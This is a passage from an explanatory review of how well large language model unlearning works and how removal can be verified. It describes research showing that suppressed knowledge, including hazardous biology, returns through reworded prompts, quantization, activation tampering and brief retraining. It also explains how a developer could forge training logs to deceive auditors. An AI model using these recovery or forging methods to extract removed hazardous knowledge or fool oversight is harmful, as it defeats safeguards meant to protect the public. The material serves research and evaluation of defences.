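Suppose $A$ is 0.5 for the reference model. An unlearned model with $A=0.1$ scores −80, because the forgotten texts still look like training data. A model with $A=0.9$ scores +80, because the forgotten texts look even less like training data than texts it was never trained on. An attacker could identify the forgotten texts in either case, so the ideal score is zero.

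*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case for NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set. The unlearned model reproduced almost nothing from the news articles, as its overlap with them fell from 58.4 to 0.3. But its privacy score went from −99.8 to +107.2. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities could probably have worked out which articles someone had asked to remove.

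Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, not whether it holds the facts in that text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that it is the wrong measure for preventing misuse, which depends on what information the model holds. A model could show no sign of training on the leaked letter and still hold Ines Falk's address from another source.

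### Probes of internal activations

A probe tests whether a simple classifier can read the right answer from a model's activations. The classifier usually computes $w^{T}h+b$, where $h$ is the activation vector and the weights $w$ and constant $b$ are learned. The sign of the result gives the answer. Probes can reveal knowledge that the model retrieves internally but doesn't express in its output or probabilities.

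Lynch and colleagues trained probes on two-option questions about Harry Potter. On the easy questions, the probes identified the right answer as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original. This is fairly strong evidence that unlearning did not remove the knowledge.

A failed probe is only weak evidence that knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. RMU disrupts activations on dangerous text, so a probe may find nothing unless a different prompt avoids the disruption. A probe also examines only the activations produced by the chosen prompts, so it can miss knowledge stored in the weights.

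### Where edited-out facts survive

Researchers can also use activations to locate an old fact after an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. In their example, an edited model correctly completes "The President of the United States is", but answers "Joe Biden" again when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

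Xie's team opened prompts with this type of question, the old answer repeated, or a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. AlphaEdit succeeded on every ordinary prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the summary brought back the old answer in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. These percentages don't apply to edits in general, because the team had built the test from cases in which models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (another editing method) went back to the old answer.

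To find the source, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the opening, then copied activations from the run with the opening into the run without it, one layer at a time. In the later layers, copying the activation at the last token was enough to make the old answer more probable than the new one. Certain late attention blocks were adding the old answer at that token, while the MLPs reduced its probability.

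Each attention block consists of several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens separately. After an edit with ROME, switching off the heads that most strongly favoured the old answer reduced its probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. The team then split each head's output $z$ into fixed directions $u_i$ from its output matrix:

$$z=\sum_i \lambda_i u_i,\qquad \lambda_i=\sigma_i\,v_i^{T}x$$

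The matrix fixes $\sigma_i$ and $v_i$, while the input $x$ determines how much of each direction the head writes. Removing the 10% of directions that contributed most to the old answer lowered its probability from 61.4% to 48.6%. In an unlearned Llama model with 3 billion weights, the same kind of removal lowered the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54.0% to 29.0%.

Old knowledge could plausibly survive in these heads, since ROME changes one MLP matrix and leaves the attention weights alone. But the openings contain the old answer, and attention heads are good at copying from earlier in a prompt. A model that had never learned who was president might also say "Joe Biden" after reading a summary of his career. Without the same test on such a model, it is unclear how much of the old answer comes from the weights rather than the prompt.

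### Compressing the weights

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to a small set of values, and developers widely use it to run models on cheaper hardware. It can also be used to test whether knowledge returns after unlearning. Rounding can erase the small weight changes made by unlearning, revealing knowledge that neither prompts nor probes reach while those changes are intact. Simple rounding uses no text, so it can't teach the model anything, and any knowledge that returns must already have been in the weights.

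With $N$ bits per weight, the simplest method replaces each weight $w$ with

$$Q(w)=\Delta\times\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Zhang's team illustrates this with a largest weight of 200. The step $\Delta$ is then 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both values round to 25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change remains. A small change survives at 4 bits only if it crosses a rounding boundary, as a change from 37 to 38 would, but few weights lie that close to a boundary.

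Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the rest of the model. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, for example, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama-3-8B. These are the overlap scores for reproducing passages from the Harry Potter books, where lower means less memorised text:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
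| Reference model | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, retain-set matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

"Matching" trains the model to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. Unlearning by gradient ascent alone survives compression only because it ruins the model, which also scores zero on the knowledge it should have kept.

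Across the methods that protect the retain set, Zhang and colleagues report that models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. These averages include what a reference model would score anyway, but the increase at 4 bits remains after subtracting that score. For gradient ascent with matching, the 4-bit model recovers $(75.6-13.6)/(85.3-13.6)=86\%$ of the difference between the compressed reference model and the compressed original. At full precision, the same model scored slightly below the reference model. Two more advanced compression methods gave similar results on the news articles.

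Zhang and his co-authors also proposed a remedy that makes larger changes, but only to the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text. In tests on the books, it reduced the 4-bit score for NPO with retain-set training from 66.0 to 0.0. When used with gradient ascent and retain-set training, however, it lowered the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. The team describes the remedy as very sensitive to its settings.

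### Brief retraining and the recovered share

A relearning test can reveal knowledge that survives rounding as well as prompts and probes, because training actively searches for weight changes that make the model answer again. A convenient measure of how much returns is the recovered share:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{\text{accuracy after relearning}-\text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{chance}}$$

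In an invented example with four-option questions, guessing gets 25% right. The original model gets 65% right, unlearning reduces this to 27%, and brief retraining brings it back to 57%. The recovered share is $(57-25)/(65-25)=80\%$. Dividing 57 by 65 would give 88%, but by that measure a model that only guessed would seem to retain 38% of the knowledge.

A high recovered share is evidence of surviving knowledge only if the retraining didn't teach the answers again. When Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the "Who's Harry Potter" model on 8,000 sentences from the books, its familiarity score rose close to the original model's. Those sentences came from the text the model was supposed to have forgotten, so they may have taught the model some of it again.

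Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the others. For example, if a model has unlearned 500 people's addresses, an evaluator retrains it on 400 of them and asks for the other 100. One person's address doesn't reveal another's, so if the model now gives one of those 100 correctly, that address must have remained in its weights.

Their definition of removal is correspondingly strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when the mutual information

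$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

so that nobody could learn anything about the answer from the unlearned weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should end up with weights that don't differ in any predictable way.

The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B and three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of historical events, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlaps. Each test had 628 facts for retraining and 157 for evaluation. Deeb and Roger considered only unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5%.

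For facts from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a ratio of 88% would mean a recovered share of 81%. The conclusion that most of the knowledge had only been hidden still holds after this correction.

The result was different for random birthdays that the model had just learned by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the ratio stayed below 35%, which is little better than guessing if the original model was close to perfect. But RMU left most of these birthdays recoverable. To check that retraining on some birthdays doesn't reveal others, Deeb and Roger tested a model that had never learned any of them, and it reached at most 31.2%.

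TOFU and MUSE also start by fine-tuning a model on the material it will later forget. Their results may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. This applies to agents' results on TOFU too, including EvoMU's.

A low score after retraining on related facts doesn't guarantee removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some might not help recover the rest. Deeb and Roger built one model that hid particular birthdays while keeping others available, and retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The retraining test doesn't work well for skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that are learned independently.

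### Eight methods under attack

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They made 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked each in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, while the other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, deleting weights or retraining it.

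The table shows the best version of six of the methods. RepNoise adds noise to activations on harmful text, and ELM trains the model to write about a topic without expert knowledge. Representation rerouting turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. TAR trains the model to withstand simulated retraining. The recovered share is calculated from the other figures, with 70% as the original accuracy and 25% as chance. It uses the strongest of the six tampering attacks, which was not always retraining.

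| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share | Conversation score (original 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 71% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 89% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 24% | 0.12 |

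Several of these methods would have looked successful if they had been tested only with prompt attacks. Representation rerouting had the best overall balance between forgetting and usefulness, and no prompt attack raised its accuracy above 28%. Tampering brought back almost all the removed knowledge, undoing more than 30 percentage points of forgetting for every method that kept the model useful, and retraining never needed more than 16 steps. TAR held up much better, but its model often struggled to write fluently, which lowered its conversation score.

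These results are also relevant to models whose weights are secret. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. When the UK AI Security Institute added a private prompt attack that the rest of the team had not seen, the same was true of 60 models. So retraining can give a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might extract. However, all 65 models came from one original model, and Che and colleagues warn that others may behave differently.

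### Which methods hold up, and when suppression is enough

Unlearning methods don't all fail in the same way. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* finds that methods acting on output probabilities, such as NPO, generally resist retraining on the forgotten subject better, while methods acting on activations, such as RMU, better resist fine-tuning on unrelated material. Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays fit this pattern, since gradient difference withstood retraining and RMU did not. In Che's experiments, though, RMU withstood the strongest attack better than gradient difference did. The better choice probably depends on the model, the knowledge to be removed and the kind of retraining a developer expects.

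Developers can also argue that many uses don't require removal. Shankar and colleagues match each threat to a level of protection. They consider suppression sufficient for copyrighted text, because the harm occurs when a model reproduces it. For memorised personal data, the model's internal trace must also be weakened, since an attacker may use membership inference or relearning. For hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors, they require true forgetting, which no method they reviewed achieves.

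Deeb and Roger also accept that safety does not always require removal. But they worry that evaluators, who can't try every jailbreak, tend to overestimate how well suppression will hold.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, true forgetting seems the right standard for hazardous knowledge, because anyone can then retrain the model. That standard is probably too strict for a model that users can reach only through prompts. If the best attack raises accuracy from 26% to 28%, as with representation rerouting, suppression has made misuse considerably harder. The developer still has to test the version that users will reach, because compressing the model before release could undo the suppression even if no one attacks it.

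## What would show that a removed capability is gone?

If a test extracts a supposedly forgotten answer from a model, the knowledge is still there, as long as the test didn't supply the answer and the model didn't guess it. Failing to extract the answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because another method might succeed. In Che's experiments, for instance, tampering recovered knowledge that prompt attacks had failed to reach. So a developer who claims that a capability is gone has to explain how strongly the failed attempts support that claim, or find another kind of evidence.

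### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that every attempt of a certain kind has the same chance $p$ of extracting the answer, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

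The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. For 300 failures, the exact bound is 0.99% and the rule of thumb gives 1%. To lower the bound to one in a million, an evaluator would need three million failures.

The attempts also have to be independent. If an evaluator writes 30 rewordings of each of 10 questions, the 300 prompts may provide little more evidence than 10 independent attempts, for which the bound is 26%. Similarly, Sol's perfect score for withholding facts in IWIBench is consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% if its nine answers are independent, and up to 63% if only the three facts are.

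Testing more attempts of one kind, such as questions in English, doesn't show whether other kinds, such as questions in Spanish or retraining, would succeed. Even within one pool of prompts, a bound on the average success rate can hide an attack that always works. Suppose one prompt in a thousand in the evaluator's pool uses such a jailbreak. A random sample of 300 prompts will include no such prompt 74% of the time. The bound of 1% is then correct, since the average success rate over the pool is only 0.1%, but an attacker who knows the jailbreak will succeed every time. It makes more sense to give a separate bound for each kind of attempt.

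### A guarantee that covers every attack on the weights

Certified unlearning replaces the list of attempts with a mathematical proof. It compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce different models, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out. The definition therefore compares probabilities and not individual models. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

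$$\Pr[U(A(D),D_f)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus D_f)\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

The definition is strong because $S$ can be any set. Suppose $S$ contains all the weights from which some attack recovers Ines Falk's address, and that the attack works on 1% of models retrained without the leaked letter, by lucky guesses. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, it works on at most $1.105\times1\%+0.001\%$, or about 1.11%, of the unlearned models. This holds for retraining attacks and for attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon=5$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 148, so the limit in this example is above 100% and no longer restricts how often the attack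 works.

Typical certified methods move the weights towards where retraining would have put them, then add enough random noise to hide the remaining difference. They need a proof that this difference is small, which is hard to get for a large language model because the proofs usually assume a loss with a simple shape, such as a bowl with one lowest point. The loss of a deep network doesn't have such a shape. Bogen and her co-authors give two further reasons why removal guarantees from older kinds of machine learning don't carry over: the methods generally have to be part of the original training rather than applied to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B, and they take too much computation at that scale.

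The definition also requires a known $D_f$, which many requests to remove a fact or skill lack. Testing can't replace the proof either, because a developer would have to retrain the model many times to estimate the two distributions, and even one retraining is usually too expensive.

One exact method reduces the retraining needed by splitting the data into parts, training a model on each and combining the models' answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose data included it. This works well when a customer withdraws one file, but it doesn't help much with knowledge of virology, which is spread over every part.

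### Why the weights can't prove how they came about

Even if the unlearning method is certified, an outsider still has to know that the developer ran it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can establish this from the weights. In the simplest case, two users upload the same photo and one withdraws it. Training on the remaining copy could have produced the same model, so the developer could claim nothing needs to change.

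Thudi's team extends this to records that aren't identical. In ordinary training, each step uses a batch of $b$ examples and moves the weights by their average gradient:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, $w_t=10$, and a learning rate of 0.1. One batch contains an ordinary example with gradient 2 and the record to forget, with gradient 4. The average gradient is 3, so the new weight is 9.7. Another batch, with two ordinary examples whose gradients are 1 and 5, has the same average and produces the same new weight.

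A developer who kept a log of the training, with the batches and the weights at each step, can falsify it to make it appear that a record was never used. The developer replaces each logged batch that contains the record with one that doesn't but gives almost the same step. An auditor who recomputes the steps will find that they fit the log, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Thudi and his co-authors call this forging.

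The match needn't be perfect, because auditors have to tolerate small differences in arithmetic between computers. Large batches make forging easier because averaging $b$ gradients, each with variance $\sigma^2$, reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/b$, so any two large batches from the same source give nearly the same step. The team tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, a simple random search found substitutes that put the weights within about $10^{-6}$ of the originals. When the search could use only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the difference was still below $10^{-4}$.

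These are early results on a tiny network. The differences are absolute distances, which shrink when the training steps do, so they may make forging look somewhat easier than it is. Thudi and colleagues concede that a better verification scheme might catch this attack. But they also show, with a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the experiment, that for any tolerance above zero there are datasets whose training logs fit other data equally well.

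The argument is about the history of the weights, which matters when a person asks whether a company used her data. That history matters less for dangerous capabilities. If a model still explains how to enhance a virus, the knowledge is in its weights, regardless of which batches are in the log. If no attack could recover the knowledge, it would hardly matter for safety that the developer had once trained the model on it.

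For claims about data, Thudi and colleagues conclude that developers can only prove which procedure they followed. An auditable procedure would have to record at least:

- **The algorithm and its settings.** A certified method guarantees nothing if the developer ran a different one.
- **The data used in each step.** Verifiable computation, which gives checkable evidence that a program ran on particular inputs, could establish this.
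- **The origin of the data.** Otherwise the developer could search for substitute batches first and then carry out a verifiable computation on those.

An unalterable log would not be enough, because the developer could create a second log. Thudi and colleagues do not say exactly which rules about the origin of data would prevent forging. One plausible safeguard would be for the auditor to choose the batch order at random before training starts. Thudi and colleagues expect such checks to cost too much for ordinary users, so a regulator might have to carry them out.

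### Why perfect deletion doesn't prevent the output

Even if an auditor confirms every step and the developer has retrained the model without the leaked letter, the model could still give Ines Falk's address. One newspaper article in the retained data might say that she lives above her bakery, and another that the bakery is at 12 Mill Lane. The model could infer her address by combining the two.

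Bogen and colleagues' argument about law and policy centres on the difference between removing data's influence on a model and suppressing what the model produces. They argue that neither can replace the other. If the law requires a company to stop using someone's data, filtering the model's answers doesn't satisfy it. Deleting data may also fail to stop an unwanted output, because generative models are built to produce things that weren't in their training data.

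They give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed images include people's own photos with the character in them. The same can happen with dangerous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry. Removing all high-school chemistry from the training data would prevent this, but few people would want the resulting model.

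The reference model is also less clear-cut than the formal definition suggests, because someone has to decide what goes into the forget set. To remove Spider-Man from an image generator, a developer could delete only the copyrighted pictures, also delete photos of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes, or delete everything to do with comic books. Each choice gives a different reference model, and an unlearned model might match one but not another.

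A user can also restore deleted information through the prompt. If someone pastes a scientific paper into the conversation, a capable model can reason about it even if it never saw the paper in training. So a capability can be missing from the weights and still be available to anyone who has the right document.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should expect reasonable efforts, not perfect results, and they doubt that the technology will improve much soon. That seems right for guarantees about everything a model might produce, but it is too pessimistic as a reason to give up on deletion. After deletion, a person has to find the right document, paste it in and understand the answer, which is much harder than just asking.

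### Models that never saw the data

The best practical evidence on what deletion can achieve comes from models trained without the unwanted data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the data, and the others after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

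The filter has two stages:

1. **A list of terms.** Another language model drew up the list from 24,453 scientific documents about dangerous biology. A program checks every training document for these terms. Over 90% of the documents contain too few of them to need any further attention.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model reads the remaining documents and decides which of them really concern dangerous biology.

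The full process took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as the training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags, which was 8.4% of those in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version filters the main phase in the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removes only 5.0% of documents.

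On WMDP's biology questions, a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% right, nearly matching the unfiltered model's 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out about 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models on 1,076 questions without showing them the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on those 1,076 questions, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

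The main result is that the filtered models resisted retraining on text about dangerous biology more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguard added after training, circuit breaking (which Che's team calls representation rerouting). The team retrained the models on 305 million tokens, for up to 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

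The figure of 10,000 steps is limited evidence. An attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used to train the models. A well-funded attacker could run a much longer attack. The models were also weak by current standards, and a stronger one could probably work out more from the biology left in its training data. WMDP measures knowledge of facts, so the experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model could plan or carry out laboratory work.

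Filtering also failed to stop models from doing well on questions about a scientific abstract when the prompt contained the abstract with the answer. Circuit breaking made models fail even then, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Teaching the models false biology was meant to strengthen the protection, but it often raised their scores.

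Filtering adds little work when a developer is about to train a new model, but a developer who already has a model would have to retrain it completely. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had by August 2025 publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. These are claims about a procedure, and outsiders can't check them without a record of the kind that Thudi and colleagues describe.

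The filtered models are also a useful standard for judging unlearned models. Any model can learn dangerous biology with enough training, so relearning alone doesn't prove that an unlearned model had kept any of that knowledge. Researchers need to check whether it relearns faster than a model that never knew the subject. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so others can use them as a realistic reference for this comparison.

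### Matching outputs and starting afresh

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made that comparison under nearly ideal conditions. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean text, and a reference model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was almost zero, so that, judged by its outputs, it had completely unlearned Korean.

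When both models were retrained on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with a model that had learned arithmetic and then had to forget multiplication and division. This is probably the clearest evidence that matching a reference model's outputs, even almost perfectly, doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

The experiment included another student model, which started from random weights and learned to match the same teacher's outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The two students differed only in whether they had previously been trained on Korean.

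Distilling a model after unlearning may make the removal last. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to match the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher first unlearns a capability, even superficially, its outputs no longer show the capability, so the student has little to learn it from. Developers often distil models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

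Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damage is

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give $0.4\times0.5+0.06\times0.2=0.212$. The old weight has mostly shrunk, and the noise adds only a little. At $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 the student starts from random weights.

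More damage makes the unlearning more durable but lengthens the repair. At UNDO's strongest settings on the language and arithmetic tasks, the treated model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60 to 80% as much computation as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

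UNDO did less well on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the team used it to remove the biology and computer security knowledge that WMDP tests. It slowed relearning in every case, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and usefulness. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's original training. They may be right, but a full repair would take far more training, and they haven't shown that it would match the earlier results.

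Distillation also passes on whatever remains of the removed capability in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU still answered 6.8% of the forgotten problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for a better method, and its addition and subtraction were damaged more. The student distilled from the RMU teacher also relearned faster. The relearning tests in the language and arithmetic experiments lasted 500 steps, a twentieth of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, so they are weaker evidence about a determined attacker.

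### Keeping the knowledge where it can be deleted

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to stop training from spreading knowledge over weights that also do other things. The developer sets aside some of the network's weights and labels the data that may have to go. When the model trains on labelled text, a mask blocks the gradient everywhere else. In its simplest form, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(m\odot g)$$

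where $m$ contains a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each that may not, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If a virology text has the gradient $(2,3)$ for two weights and only the second is set aside, the mask $(0,1)$ turns this into $(0,3)$. The text then changes only the second weight. After training, the developer deletes the weights set aside, and what they learned should go with them.

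*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces a refined version, Selective Gradient Masking, and compares it with filtering. The researchers trained models on Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. Masking gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter did.

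The likely reason is that labels are never perfect. When a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it, and the knowledge can end up in any of its weights. With masking, articles that the labels missed still mostly changed the weights set aside for biology. Once those weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject seems to change mainly those weights. This could make masking more practical than filtering for subjects that are hard to define precisely.

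The comparison measures removal by how badly the model predicts biology text, so a better balance in that comparison doesn't by itself show that the model will be slow to relearn the subject. However much the method is refined, a developer still has to decide before training what might need to be removed, which is possible for virology but not for a letter that leaks next year. Like filtering, masking also doesn't prevent the model from rebuilding knowledge from what it keeps.

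### Which evidence supports which claim

Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators set their limits for success before they see the results, and that they treat a claim as unsupported if a test for it is missing. They also ask for evidence that the rest of the model still works. Every claim in the table needs this evidence, because a ruined model would pass most tests of forgetting. The table lists the claims roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

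| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't give the answer to ordinary questions | Many independent questions without a single success, and the resulting $3/n$ bound |
| People who can only send prompts are unlikely to get the answer | The best result from many different attacks on the version that users will reach, with brief retraining as a cautious estimate of attacks nobody has tried |
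| The weights no longer hold the knowledge in recoverable form | Retraining on some of the forgotten facts brings back the others no better than in a model that never knew them, and other ways of tampering also fail |
| The model can't easily regain the capability | The number of steps and tokens of direct retraining that it withstands, compared with a model that never had the capability, and its results with relevant documents in the prompt |
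| The data had no influence on the weights | Retraining without the data or a certified method, with an auditable record of the computation and of where the data came from |
| Nobody could rebuild the capability from what the model still knows | No finite set of tests is enough, though failures by skilled people with documents and time to retrain the model would make the claim more plausible |

A stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. A model retrained without the leaked letter meets the standard for removing the data's influence, but it may still work out the address when a user asks for it.

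*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence that a capability is hard to regain, in its filtered models. That evidence does not extend to attacks stronger than those tested, or to prompts that include relevant documents. The evidence for unlearning by agents is much weaker. IWIBench supports only the claim about ordinary questions. EvoMU's relearning test goes further, but it compares the model with others that had also unlearned the biology. Comparing it with a model that had never learned the biology would be better, because that would show how much of the delay in relearning was due to missing knowledge.

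## Does removal hold once the model has memory and tools?

Removing information from a model's weights doesn't stop an agent from giving it out if the agent can find it elsewhere. Many agents keep notes between conversations and call tools such as search engines and databases, but most tests of unlearning examine the model alone. Two benchmarks from 2026 that examine the whole agent show that a test of the weights can miss a great deal, but they provide less evidence about whether memory and tools undo unlearning.

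### One address, three routes

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, distinguish three routes by which an agent can hold or regain information. Suppose a company's support agent runs on the model that learned Ines Falk's address from the leaked letter, and an engineer has since unlearned it from the weights. The address can still reach a user in three ways:

- **Weights.** If unlearning only suppressed the address, a reworded question may bring it out.
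- **Memory.** Last month Falk asked the agent about a delivery. The agent saved the conversation, a summary of it, and an embedding, which is a vector that lets a search find the text by its meaning. Unlearning the weights changed none of these. When someone asks about Falk, the software adds the summary to the prompt.
- **Tool calls.** The agent can look Falk up in the customer database and read the address in the result.

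Information can also pass from one route to another. If the agent reads the address in the database and saves the conversation, the address is back in memory. If the company later trains the model on saved conversations, the address is back in the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow.

Xu and colleagues therefore require a removal claim to hold on every such path, and to still hold after the agent has done more work. They add that an operator can change only the parts it controls, and that another company's confirmation of a deletion doesn't verify that the deletion happened. But not every copy has to be deleted. If the company needs Falk's address for deliveries, it should keep the address in the database and restrict who can look it up.

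### AUBench: does memory bring the answers back?

AUBench, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, puts information about TOFU's invented authors in an agent's memory and on a simulated web of 800 local pages that the agent can search. The memory uses Mem0, a software package that extracts facts from text and retrieves the most relevant ones for each question.

The team took versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B that had learned about all 200 authors and made each model unlearn ten of them, using gradient difference, NPO and KL minimisation separately. KL minimisation combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs on the retain set. Each of the six resulting models answered 200 questions about the ten unlearned authors and 3,800 about the other 190.

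The score is token F1, which is twice the number of words that the answer shares with the reference, divided by the total number of words in both. A 10-word answer that shares 6 words with a 14-word reference scores $12/24=50\%$. These are the averages over the models:

| Condition | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, alone | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Unlearned models, alone | 29.7% | 34.9% |
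| With memory | 33.7% | 56.8% |
| With search | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| With memory and search | 20.6% | 39.8% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed. In their clearest example, Qwen was unlearned with KL minimisation, and its score on the forgotten authors rose from 16.8% without memory to 30.1% with it.

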